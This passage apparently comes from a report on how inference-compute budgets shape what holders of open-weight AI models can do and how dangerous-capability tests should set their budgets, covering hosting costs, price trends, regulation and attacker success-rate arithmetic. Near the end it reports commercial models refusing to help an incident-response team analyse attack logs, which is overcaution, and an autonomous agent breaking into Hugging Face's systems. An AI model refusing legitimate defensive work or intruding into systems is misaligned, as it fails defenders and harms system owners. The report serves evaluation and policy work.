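| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 613 | $1,839 |

The whole run took 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 processor-hours, because the system finished rounds that were already under way and kept working on problems 3 and 6. Completing it within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours would take more than 500 processors. Someone with eight processors would need about three days to find the four complete proofs and over a week to produce all six submissions. Someone with so few processors could therefore repeat most of the result, but not within the contest's time limit.

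The variation in token use across problems is as important as the total. One full solution took 40 times as many tokens as another, and a budget of 40 million tokens per problem would have been enough for three of the four. Beyond that, returns fell quickly. The system had all its submissions within 100 minutes and made no further progress during the contest. Four hours after the deadline, it found a better proof for problem 6, using another 610 million tokens. Independent mathematicians gave that proof four points, compared with one for the earlier proof.

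Extra attempts also raised scores little unless they came from different weights. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, increasing the number of first-round proofs from 128 to 256 with the same version of the model raised the score from 135 to 139. When Moshkov and colleagues instead spent the extra tokens on 64 proofs by another version, the score rose to 159. They trained that second version on 512 processors, which few holders of the weights could afford, but anyone can now download it.

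### Proofs that a computer can check

Any of these model-based checkers can accept a mistaken proof. During the olympiad, the Nemotron system's internal scores overestimated its result by about two points, all on problems 3 and 6. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this problem because its software accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple scaffold for editing a Lean file, seeing the errors and trying again until the proof passes or the budget runs out. With it, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 598 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, at an average of $1.08 each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a large open-weight model from 2025, solved only 47 with 1,024 attempts per problem. *Beyond the Library* estimates that this cost about $18 per problem.

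*LEVER* (2026) gives V4 Flash's official prices per million tokens as $0.66 for output, $0.22 for new input, and $0.007 for input still stored on the server from an earlier turn. If 90% of the input is stored, $1.08 buys about a million tokens of output and 15 million of input. The research group could easily afford that, but its budget of a million tokens would be far too small if input tokens count toward it.

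More spending continued to help on harder problems. On 100 formal statements of research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, V4 Flash proved 50 with a limit of about $0.30 per problem and 64 with a limit of $4.89. With a perfect verifier, that is a gain of nearly 12 points per tenfold increase in the limit. But better weights made a larger difference. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, V4 Flash proved 43 with a limit of $14, while the closed GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 with $38.

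The scaffold also mattered. With the same V4 Flash weights, h1 solved 89% of the full PutnamBench set in a single attempt, while a more basic setup solved 54.5% of a sample in 32 attempts. Moalla and colleagues warn about such comparisons because a single h1 attempt can be much longer than one of the 32, so better software does not account for all of the difference.

### How far skill replaces compute

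At equal compute, careful use added about 10 percentage points to Nemotron's practice score and 20 to Gemini's proof score. In the third AIMO contest, the top entry was 13 points above Nitarach's average, though some of that lead may be luck, since a leaderboard shows the best of many runs. In Lean, scores rose by nearly 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gains of 10 to 20 points would take roughly 7 to 50 times as much compute. This conversion is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that skill can make up for much of a thousandfold disadvantage in compute.

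Skill is an advantage only while others lack it. Dang and colleagues published their prompts, and Moshkov and colleagues published their code and weights, so a company with a data centre can use them too. If it does, a group with a smaller budget still gets better results by using them, but may be no closer to matching the company.

The contests' compute limits also don't cover training. NVIDIA's winning entry in the second AIMO contest ran within the same limits as everyone else's, but the team had first trained its model on 540,000 problems. A holder of open weights with a different kind of task might also have to pay for such training.

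### Old problems and new ones

Solutions to the 2024 Putnam had been public for almost a year when DeepSeekMath-V2 appeared, and most of PutnamBench is much older, so models may have seen some of these proofs in training. The AIMO problems and the 2026 olympiad avoid most of this risk. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a further contest in which experts will grade proofs for six olympiad-style problems. It allows only a few families of models whose developers also publish the training data, because leaks are easier to detect when the data is public.

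In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran the hardest recent test. It gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems, and 30 experts graded the answers.

| System | Weights | Problems solved out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, built on GPT-6 Astra | closed | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | closed | 7 | $36 |
| A system built on Kimi K3 | open | 0 | about $2,000 |

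Every answer from the Kimi K3 system contained major errors, and the reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The test covered only ten problems and used one scaffold, so K3's true success rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and better software might raise it. For GPT-6 Astra, a scaffold that cost 52 times as much solved two more problems, and First Proof warns that access to compute may become a barrier in basic mathematical research. But compute was not the main obstacle for K3 users, who could spend $200 per problem and get no correct answers, while a customer of the closed model paid $3.60 per problem and got most of them right.

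## What different holders can afford to run

In the example of the research group and the company, the group can use a million tokens on a problem and the company a billion. At the average price in AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, that costs 46 cents for the group and $460 for the company. A small research group could pay $460 for one important problem, but 1,000 such problems a day would cost it $460,000 a day.

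### The cost of a long attempt

AISI estimated in July 2026 that a 100-million-token attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. All three figures are far below what that many tokens would cost at the usual prices for new text. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus, according to *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft from early 2026, so 100 million tokens of new input alone would cost $500.

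The average is so low because an agent mostly rereads its own history. Over 2,000 turns with an average of 50,000 tokens of history, it reads 100 million tokens but may write only a million. The server can keep the results of its earlier calculations in memory and process only the new text on each turn. Hosts charge much less for this stored, or cached, input.

AISI doesn't give the split between the kinds of token. Its Opus figure would fit an attempt with 97 million tokens of stored input, two million of new input and one million of output, if stored input costs a tenth of the normal price:

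97 × $0.50 + 2 × $5 + 1 × $25 = $83.50.

If the host stored nothing, the same attempt would cost $520. V4-Pro's average of 1.2 cents is possible only if DeepSeek charges about a cent or less per million tokens of stored input.

The price per token can still mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. AISI therefore also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

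| Models compared | Cost of a 100-million-token attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 is 1.8 times cheaper than Opus per token and 2.5 times cheaper per solved task. V4-Pro is 71 times cheaper per token but only 45 times cheaper per solved task, probably because it used more tokens on each task. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

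On harder tasks, the cost per success also includes the failed attempts. At $1.19 per attempt against $85 for Opus, V4-Pro would be cheaper per success even if it succeeded only a fiftieth as often, but not if it never succeeded.

Prices also vary widely among recent open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, about a third less than K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Huxiu calculates that a million input tokens plus a million output tokens would cost 16 times as much with K3.1 Pro as with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at off-peak times, and eight times as much at peak times, when DeepSeek's price doubles.

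### Hosting a very large model

These are prices for tokens from a shared server. A holder who wants to run the model privately has to pay for enough hardware to load it, however few tokens it produces.

K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks. It greatly reduces arithmetic but saves no memory, because the next token may use different sub-networks.

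Even the compressed 1.4-terabyte file would fill 18 H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Servers usually have eight processors, so the holder needs three servers. That leaves about half a terabyte of memory for the stored text of current requests. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would fill 70 processors and require nine servers.

At $3 per processor-hour, three servers cost $72 an hour, or about $52,600 a month. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the purchase price of a server for a compressed version of DeepSeek V3.2, a model a quarter of the size, at $150,000 to $200,000, so three would cost around half a million dollars. Smaller models are much cheaper to host. The draft gives about $29,000 a month for Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, or $6,500 with stronger compression.

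A private user also pays more per token. To produce a token, the processors must read the active weights from memory, which takes about as long for one request as for several. A busy host batches many requests together, so they share the time spent reading the weights. A mixture of experts needs larger batches to get the full benefit because different requests use different parts of the model.

Suppose the three servers can generate 50 tokens a second for each request. The table keeps this speed constant as requests are added, so it somewhat understates the cost of the larger batches.

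| Requests at the same time | Output tokens per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180,000 | $400 |
| 10 | 1.8 million | $40 |
| 40 | 7.2 million | $10 |
| 200 | 36 million | $2 |

A lone user pays 40 times Moonshot AI's price for output. The gap is smaller for agents, because Moonshot AI's customers also pay for the input their agents read. With the token mix from the Opus example and the same discount for stored input, a K3.1 Pro customer would pay about $33 per million output tokens, including the accompanying input. Private hosting would then break even with about 12 agents running around the clock.

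Even busy hosts rarely use their hardware fully. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on hardware prices, estimates the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on rented processors. At full use, a million output tokens cost 12 to 35 cents, depending on the processor. Under more ordinary conditions, with spare capacity for new requests, they cost 29 to 98 cents. These figures cover only the hardware.

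In Ornn's figures, these tokens cost less than half as much to produce on the A100, which NVIDIA announced in 2020, as on the newer H100. The measurements came from different setups, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If older processors are competitive, holders who can't get the newest ones are at less of a disadvantage, at least with small models.

### What renters give up

For most small holders, the cheapest way to use a large open-weight model is to buy tokens from a host. The host then receives every prompt and answer. It can keep records, refuse requests or close the account, much as the developer of a closed model can.

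AISI lists private hosting as both a benefit of open weights, because no data goes back to the developer, and a risk, because nobody can monitor what the model does on a private system. For the largest models, this benefit and risk apply mainly to holders with a lot of money. Someone who wants to use K3.1 Pro without a host seeing the text must pay $72 an hour, even to ask one question. A cloud company that rents out the servers doesn't normally read what customers run on them, but it still controls the machines and knows who is paying.

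A holder who chooses the cheapest host for an open-weight model may get weaker results than a more expensive host would provide. Ornn reports that several popular open-weight models had 18 to 22 hosts each in September 2026, and that the most expensive host charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest for output. Some of the price difference reflects quality, since hosts compress the weights to different degrees and vary in reliability.

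Someone who needs privacy but can't afford three servers can run a smaller model. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That estimate is based on general benchmarks, where small models often do unusually well, so they may lag further behind on long agent tasks.

### How fast prices fall

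Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The fall was slower in games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

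Other estimates of the decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a 5- to 10-fold fall per year between April 2024 and November 2025, using benchmarks in science, mathematics and software. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post from the company CatalystNeuro, estimates a fall of about 30-fold over the previous year and says the decline is accelerating. An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues, which Gundlach and colleagues discuss, found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold.

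The spread arises partly because Cottier and colleagues tracked the price per token, while the others tracked the cost of a whole benchmark or task. The price per token falls faster because it leaves out the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. Gundlach and colleagues also sampled more models and left out the first years of commercial language models, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

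The cost of a capability also falls faster when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An estimate that gives more weight to new capabilities will therefore show a faster decline.

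Some of the fall in closed models' prices may reflect thinner profits or investor subsidies, as Nils Lehr objects in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Open-weight models' prices are a better guide to underlying costs, because any host can offer the models and competition keeps the markup small. Using only open-weight models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year.

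Most of that improvement comes with new models, so a holder who keeps the same weights depends largely on hardware getting cheaper. Rental prices do not always fall. Ornn found that the spot price of an A100 rose 20% between March and September 2026, while the share of listed A100s rented out rose from 74% to 90%. Someone running an old model on rented A100s could have paid more per token in September than in March.

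Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a frontier model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question. A holder with a constant budget therefore gets better results each year but can afford a shrinking share of the newest models' capabilities.

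### Four budgets in tokens

The table roughly compares real budgets to show how much they can differ between holders. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts a typical AI subscription at about $20 a month and a more generous one at $200. The table uses one $20 subscription as an individual's budget and ten $200 subscriptions, or $2,000 a month, as a small firm's.

For a well-funded group, the table uses ten people who each spend as much as the median researcher at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that this researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. For a laboratory, the table uses Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

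All four holders spend the money on GLM-5.2 at AISI's average of 46 cents per million tokens, counting both reading and writing.

| Holder | Budget per day | Tokens per day | Attempts of 100 million tokens | Budget ratio to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $0.66 | 1.4 million | one every 70 days | 1 |
| Small firm | $66 | 140 million | 1.4 a day | 100 |
| Well-funded group | $24,000 | 52 billion | 520 a day | 37,000 |
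| Laboratory | $110 million | 240 trillion | 2.4 million a day | 170 million |

Each holder would get about 1.4 times as many tokens with K3.1 Pro, at the $33 per 100 million tokens estimated above, and the ratios between holders would be the same. The individual's $20 would usually buy more through a subscription, because providers sell usage allowances rather than a fixed number of tokens.

The laboratory's figure is an upper limit. Anthropic's spending also covers training, experiments and the service it sells to customers, and a company with its own hardware doesn't pay list prices for tokens. If the laboratory used 1% of the money to run one model for its own work, its budget would still be 46 times the well-funded group's and 1.7 million times the individual's.

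Budgets also vary widely within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of AI a day, nearly ten times as much as the median researcher.

Spending at the top is growing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 a day in mid-August, so the figure roughly quadrupled in about three months or less. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds an even faster recent trend. Anthropic's total compute spending is rising about fourfold a year.

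Cheaper tokens don't offset this growth, because a price cut for everyone doesn't change the ratio between budgets. If one holder's spending grows fourfold a year and another's stays constant, that ratio grows fourfold a year. On a capability curve that rises 12 points per tenfold increase, the gap would widen by about seven points a year until the richer holder reaches the plateau.

The ratios in the table are too large to convert into scores in this way. The well-funded group has 37,000 times the individual's budget, but AISI's sweeps mostly covered increases of less than a thousandfold. Some models had stopped improving by the end of the sweeps. A holder with that much money would usually do better to spread it over more tasks.

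### More copies on more tasks

A holder with more compute can run more copies of the model at once. The tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2. Every holder in the table would score 100% on them, but the individual could afford one task every nine days, the small firm 11 a day, and the well-funded group 3,900 a day. A capability curve can't show this difference because it measures success per task.

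Volume matters most when there are many separate tasks and each success is valuable. If one program in a thousand has a certain kind of security flaw, a company that checks 3,900 programs a day would find about four of these flaws a day. A firm that checks 11 a day would find about one every three months, even though its model is just as good at examining each program.

OpenAI's researchers already work with several copies of its coding agent each. By September 2026, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of the company's human researchers, Mink reports in the newsletter The Rundown AI. Mink thinks the leading companies may have an advantage from their large inference budgets and early access to their own models, but notes that its size is hard to measure.

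A day of an agent's running time isn't worth a day of human work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference systems. Failed attempts add to the running time, and someone has to find them.

Extra copies also help less when tasks depend on one another. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last one, a thousand copies finish the series no sooner than one. They can run a thousand series at once, but many will repeat the same ideas because all the copies have the same weights, so the value of the work may grow much more slowly than the number of copies.

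### The compute gap between countries

The same difference exists between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, may have much more compute than these two.

Epoch AI asks whether companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. It doubts that they can invent better algorithms faster than those rivals, or gain enough from copying algorithms, since the rivals can copy too. Distillation helps the companies with less compute more, and probably narrows the gap several-fold, but not tenfold.

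Those methods help a company build a model nearly as good as its rivals' models, but they do less to help it run as many copies. If a Chinese developer matched an American developer's model exactly but had a tenth of the inference compute, it could do only a tenth of the work with models of the same size.

Publishing the weights doesn't remove this difference and may favour the richer country. An American company with ten times Moonshot AI's inference compute could download Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro and run ten times as many copies as Moonshot AI can. Moonshot AI's customers already notice limits, and Huxiu reports complaints that a single 3D-modelling task used enough tokens to exhaust a user's allowance.

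Running more copies could also affect who builds the next model. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to use more of the best AI systems to speed up their research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 it judged this effect perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

The gap in compute could widen or narrow. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and Chinese factories can't quickly replace them. Chinese companies can also rent processors abroad, but that depends on foreign governments. On the day Moonshot AI released the weights of K3.1 Pro, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese technology company Tencent under American pressure. Huawei announced that its Atlas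 A3 and Ascend 950 systems support K3.1 Pro, so Chinese holders can run the model without American processors if Huawei can make enough of these systems.

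## Choosing test budgets for models that will be released

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it may want to know whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network. Its testers have to decide how many tokens to allow per attempt. With a million, they may miss an attack that someone with a billion could carry out, but with a billion, they may find a capability that very few people with the weights can pay for. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both large and small budgets matter, because large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve and small ones show how accessible misuse is to everyone else.

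The developer of a closed model can correct a poor choice later by tightening limits, adding filters or withdrawing the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so the tests should also cover budgets that holders will be able to afford in future. Suppose a group can spend M dollars on a task, a million tokens cost c dollars today, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After T years, the group can afford

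budget = (M/c) · r^T million tokens.

The budget depends heavily on r. At the 13-fold annual fall that Roodman and Bye estimate, it grows 169-fold in two years. With the same weights and only the 1.4-fold annual hardware improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume, it about doubles. The smaller figure is closer to what this release makes possible, though it is probably a little too low because other people will write better scaffolds for the weights and train them further. The larger figure is better for predicting when the capability will become widespread, whoever supplies it.

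### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to take account of "the computing resources available at inference time" when they assess risks. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation, and adapting test-time compute is one of the listed methods. For each risk scenario, they must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". They must give their test teams "adequate compute budgets" for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

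These provisions don't specify a number of tokens or dollars, so the required test budget depends on who the developer assumes will misuse the model. A developer can justify a small budget by assuming a lone amateur, but would need a much larger one to cover a well-funded criminal group. Considering only the amateur is hard to defend when the weights are open, because the developer can't control who downloads them.

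Another provision could let a capability that appears only at large budgets go unnoticed. A developer can skip independent outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, but two models can score the same at a small budget and very differently at a large one. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities that would materially raise the risk, but this condition helps only if someone has tested for such a difference at larger budgets.

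The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a second public draft of its guidance on misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the draft as covering the whole life of a model and calling for tests specific to each domain. The draft also calls for attention to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models. For inference budgets, that would mean comparing the new model's capability curve with that of the best open-weight model already available, since a release might add nothing at a million tokens per task but a great deal at a hundred million.

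Other rules use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act applies its stricter tier to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, Caparelli Piochi objects that the same weights can do much more with extra inference, and points out that DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Ruiloba Portilla still considers such thresholds useful, since extra inference can't fully replace training, but adds that regulators should allow for the jump in capability that inference can provide. A threshold could reasonably be used to decide which models to test, provided that regulators set it low enough, but not how many tokens to use in the tests.

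### What developers do

OpenAI tested gpt-oss under adversarial fine-tuning before releasing the weights in 2025, as Commey notes. In such a test, the evaluator trains the model further in the way an attacker might. This suits open weights, since anyone with the weights and enough skill and hardware can do the same. But testers could fine-tune a model aggressively and still set the token budget too low, stopping each attempt too early. A worst-case test therefore has to cover both further training and heavy inference.

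The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the EU code's requirements on elicitation. These practices include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores over five attempts in some chemical and biological tests.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives much more detail about compute. Meta set the model's reasoning to the maximum length. In cybersecurity tests, each attempt could last up to 24 hours and use about a million tokens, and the scaffold summarised the history whenever it reached 100,000 tokens. The million seems to count each token in the history only once. AISI's method counts tokens again each time the model rereads them, so it would give a much higher total. Muse Spark could submit up to 100 answers per exercise. Allowing only one would have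 lowered its score by 5.6 points on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises.

Meta calculated what the model would have scored if each attempt had stopped earlier. On Cybench, most successes came within the first 100,000 output tokens, but harder exercises took far more.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Muse Spark because the model is closed and users don't have the weights. The same evidence would therefore be too weak to support an open release.

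In June 2026, Meta added a mode that runs several agents at once and uses substantially more inference compute. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers tests run at the public service's settings, which users can't change. On six chemistry and biology tests, the new mode's scores ranged from 2.4 points below the ordinary model's to 6.4 points above.

Meta did not repeat the tests in which the model carries out cyberattacks. One reason was that the chat service lacks the necessary tools, and another was that the new mode would add little to the model's attack skills "for a given token budget". But a larger budget is a central part of what the mode provides, so comparing at equal budgets leaves out much of its possible effect. The lack of tools may be reason enough for a chat service, but neither reason would apply to open weights, because anyone who holds them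 can add tools and choose their own budget.

### Proposals for testing at several budgets

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish capability as a function of inference compute, along with details such as how many answers the model could submit and what feedback it received. Noam Brown proposes the same kind of curve in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference. He also wants companies to revise their preparedness frameworks (their internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities) to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

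In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Cerruti proposes including the attacker's budget in the threat model, the description of who might attack and how. Each safety claim would then state the conditions under which it holds. For example, "the model can't break into this network" might become "the model failed in 50 attempts of 100 million tokens each". Readers could see whether the test covered the attackers they worry about.

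AISI is trying to identify "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing as compute increases. Such budgets would save money on tasks where reach stops growing early, such as medical conversations. On AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget, so testers can't yet say what budget is enough. Reliability may also keep improving after reach stops growing. A model might solve the same set of tasks at 10 million and 50 million tokens but succeed much more often at the larger budget, which would matter to an attacker who can try only once.

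Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available to users and test for dangerous capabilities at that level. This works for a hosted service, where the developer sets the maximum. An open-weight model has no such maximum, so Caparelli Piochi instead recommends disclosure in the model card, the document that accompanies a release. The developer could disclose the largest budget it tested, but would still need a reason for choosing that budget.

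Evaluators could base a test budget on the money available to particular kinds of attacker and on the cost per success, which Irregular proposed measuring. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. Evaluators can compare this with what each kind of attacker has and hopes to gain. Another attempt is worthwhile to an attacker if the probability of success times the value of success exceeds the cost of the attempt. In this example, a $1 million ransom would be worth attempting, but a $200 theft would not. METR points out that the cost should ideally include everything the task requires, such as running experiments, as well as inference.

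### One success in ten runs

Suppose a model about to be released breaks into a test network in one of ten runs, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, and each run costs $50. The best estimate of its success rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. Ten runs would produce one or more successes only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.25%, and one or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 44.5%.

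| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | Chance of at least one success in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 44.5% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

The next table applies this to three attackers who can spend $20, $500 and $24,000 on the target. The $24,000 is a day's spending for the well-funded group described earlier. After two years, a run costs about $25.50 with the same weights and cheaper hardware, or $2 if newer open weights cut the cost of the same task by a factor of five each year. Each cell gives the number of runs and the chance of at least one success at a 10% success rate per run, followed in brackets by the range implied by the confidence interval.

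| Attacker's budget | Today | In two years, same weights | In two years, newer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | no runs | no runs | 10 runs: 65% (2.5% to 99.7%) |
| $500 | 10 runs: 65% (2.5% to 99.7%) | 19 runs: 86% (5% to nearly 100%) | 250 runs: nearly 100% (47% to nearly 100%) |
| $24,000 | 480 runs: nearly 100% (70% to nearly 100%) | 940 runs: nearly 100% (91% to nearly 100%) | 12,000 runs: nearly 100% throughout |

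Ten test runs are enough to show a serious risk from the attacker with $24,000, who has a 70% chance of success even at the bottom of the interval, but they show almost nothing about the attacker with $500. Another 40 runs would cost $2,000. If five of the 50 runs then succeeded, the interval for the success rate would narrow to between 3.3% and 21.8%, and the $500 attacker's chance of success today would be between 29% and 91%.

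The attacker with $20 becomes a threat within two years only if somebody releases better weights. A developer could fairly argue that its own release doesn't cause that risk, but a government planning its defences still has to prepare for it.

### When the runs aren't independent

The calculation assumes that the success rate stays the same from run to run and from the test network to a real target. Suppose the true average success rate is 10%. If every network is equally vulnerable, at least one of 50 runs against any given network would almost certainly succeed. But if the model always breaks into one network in ten and never into the rest, 50 runs against a randomly chosen network would have only a 10% chance of producing a success. One run on each of ten networks can't distinguish these cases, and ten runs on one network show little about the others, so evaluators need several runs on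 each of several networks.

Muse Spark's results on Cybench show the same problem. The model solved an average of 65.4% of the exercises in a single attempt, which would imply more than 99.9% after ten attempts if all the exercises were equally hard. The measured rate was 79.0% after ten attempts and 82.2% after 30, because the model never solved seven of the 40 exercises.

On a real network, a failed attempt can also alert the defenders. Let p be the chance that a run succeeds and d the chance that a failed run leads the defenders to shut the attacker out for good. With unlimited runs, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

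p / (p + (1 − p)d).

At p = 10% and d = 20%, that is 36%, however much the attacker can spend. With no detection it would be 100%.

Dependence between runs can help the attacker too. A failed run may still find a password or rule out an approach, and the attacker can give this information to the next run. Fifty runs that use earlier findings could succeed more often than 50 independent ones, so an estimate that assumes independence can either overstate or understate what an attacker can do.

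### Cost, forecasts and feedback

Large test budgets are expensive, and showing that a model is safe can cost more than attacking with it. Suppose an attacker can afford N runs, and the testers want to be 95% confident that its chance of success is below 50%. If all the test runs fail, they need

ln(0.05)/ln(0.5) · N = 4.3N runs.

For an attacker who can afford 50 runs, that means 216 test runs without a success, or about $10,800 at $50 each. To show that the attacker's chance is below 10%, testers need 28 times as many runs as the attacker, which cost about $71,000. These figures are for one task, and an evaluation may include dozens. Testers can save money by starting small and stopping when they find a clear danger, so they need the largest budgets mainly to support a claim of safety.

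Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that security tests are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more compute. Outside researchers may have days instead of weeks before a launch, and often share one capped connection to the model. A developer planning an open release could give evaluators the weights early, which would remove the cap, but the evaluators would have to find their own hardware. Anyone can continue testing once the weights are public, but the results can't prevent the release.

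AISI is therefore developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. Small errors grow quickly in such forecasts. Suppose testers measure a score at one million and 10 million tokens, each with an independent standard error of three points, and extend a straight line to a billion. The forecast is

S(1 billion) = S(10 million) + 2 · [S(10 million) − S(1 million)].

The forecast's standard error is 3 · √(3² + 2²), or about 11 points, so the 95% interval extends 21 points either way. This assumes that the curve is straight. A plateau would make the forecast too high, and low-budget runs can't show whether a model would solve a hard task that takes at least 30 million tokens. Forecasts seem more useful for deciding which large-budget runs to make than for replacing them. A few runs at the largest budget would show whether the forecast was wrong.

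Testers can also exaggerate a large budget's value by giving the model feedback that an attacker wouldn't have. Unlike someone breaking into a network, someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to run laboratory experiments to find out whether the model's advice was right, and a billion extra tokens wouldn't replace those experiments. For each threat, testers could run the model with and without feedback, as McFadyen and colleagues did, and rely on the results from the condition closer to the attacker's situation.

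The remaining objection to large test budgets is that the results cause alarm about capabilities nobody will pay to use. This is a fair criticism of headlines that report a success without its cost, but a weaker reason not to run the test. A state or a criminal group may pay far more than an ordinary user, and the cost will probably fall. If testers publish the cost per success with the result, readers can judge how many people would pay it.

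### Release decisions when returns are steep

Suppose models A and B can both carry out an attack with 100 million tokens, but A needs only 100,000. A test at 100 million tokens would rate them equally dangerous. Yet almost anyone who can run A could use it for the attack, while B would be dangerous mainly in the hands of people with more money. Steep returns to inference compute therefore mean that fewer holders of the weights are dangerous at first, but those who are will be more capable, since a holder with a very large budget may get well beyond anything the developer tested.

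The benefits of release also become less widely shared. A small company that wants to find flaws in its own software faces the same costs as an attacker, and it has to protect all its systems while the attacker needs only one way in. If finding the flaws takes a billion tokens per program, publishing the weights helps large companies and well-funded attackers more than this company.

But some benefits of open weights don't depend on a large budget. For example, an open model may do a task that a more capable closed model refuses. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its response team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with the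 open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware.

Commey's paper also contains a mathematical model of whether withholding weights makes society better off. It compares four policies:

- controlled access through the developer's service
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
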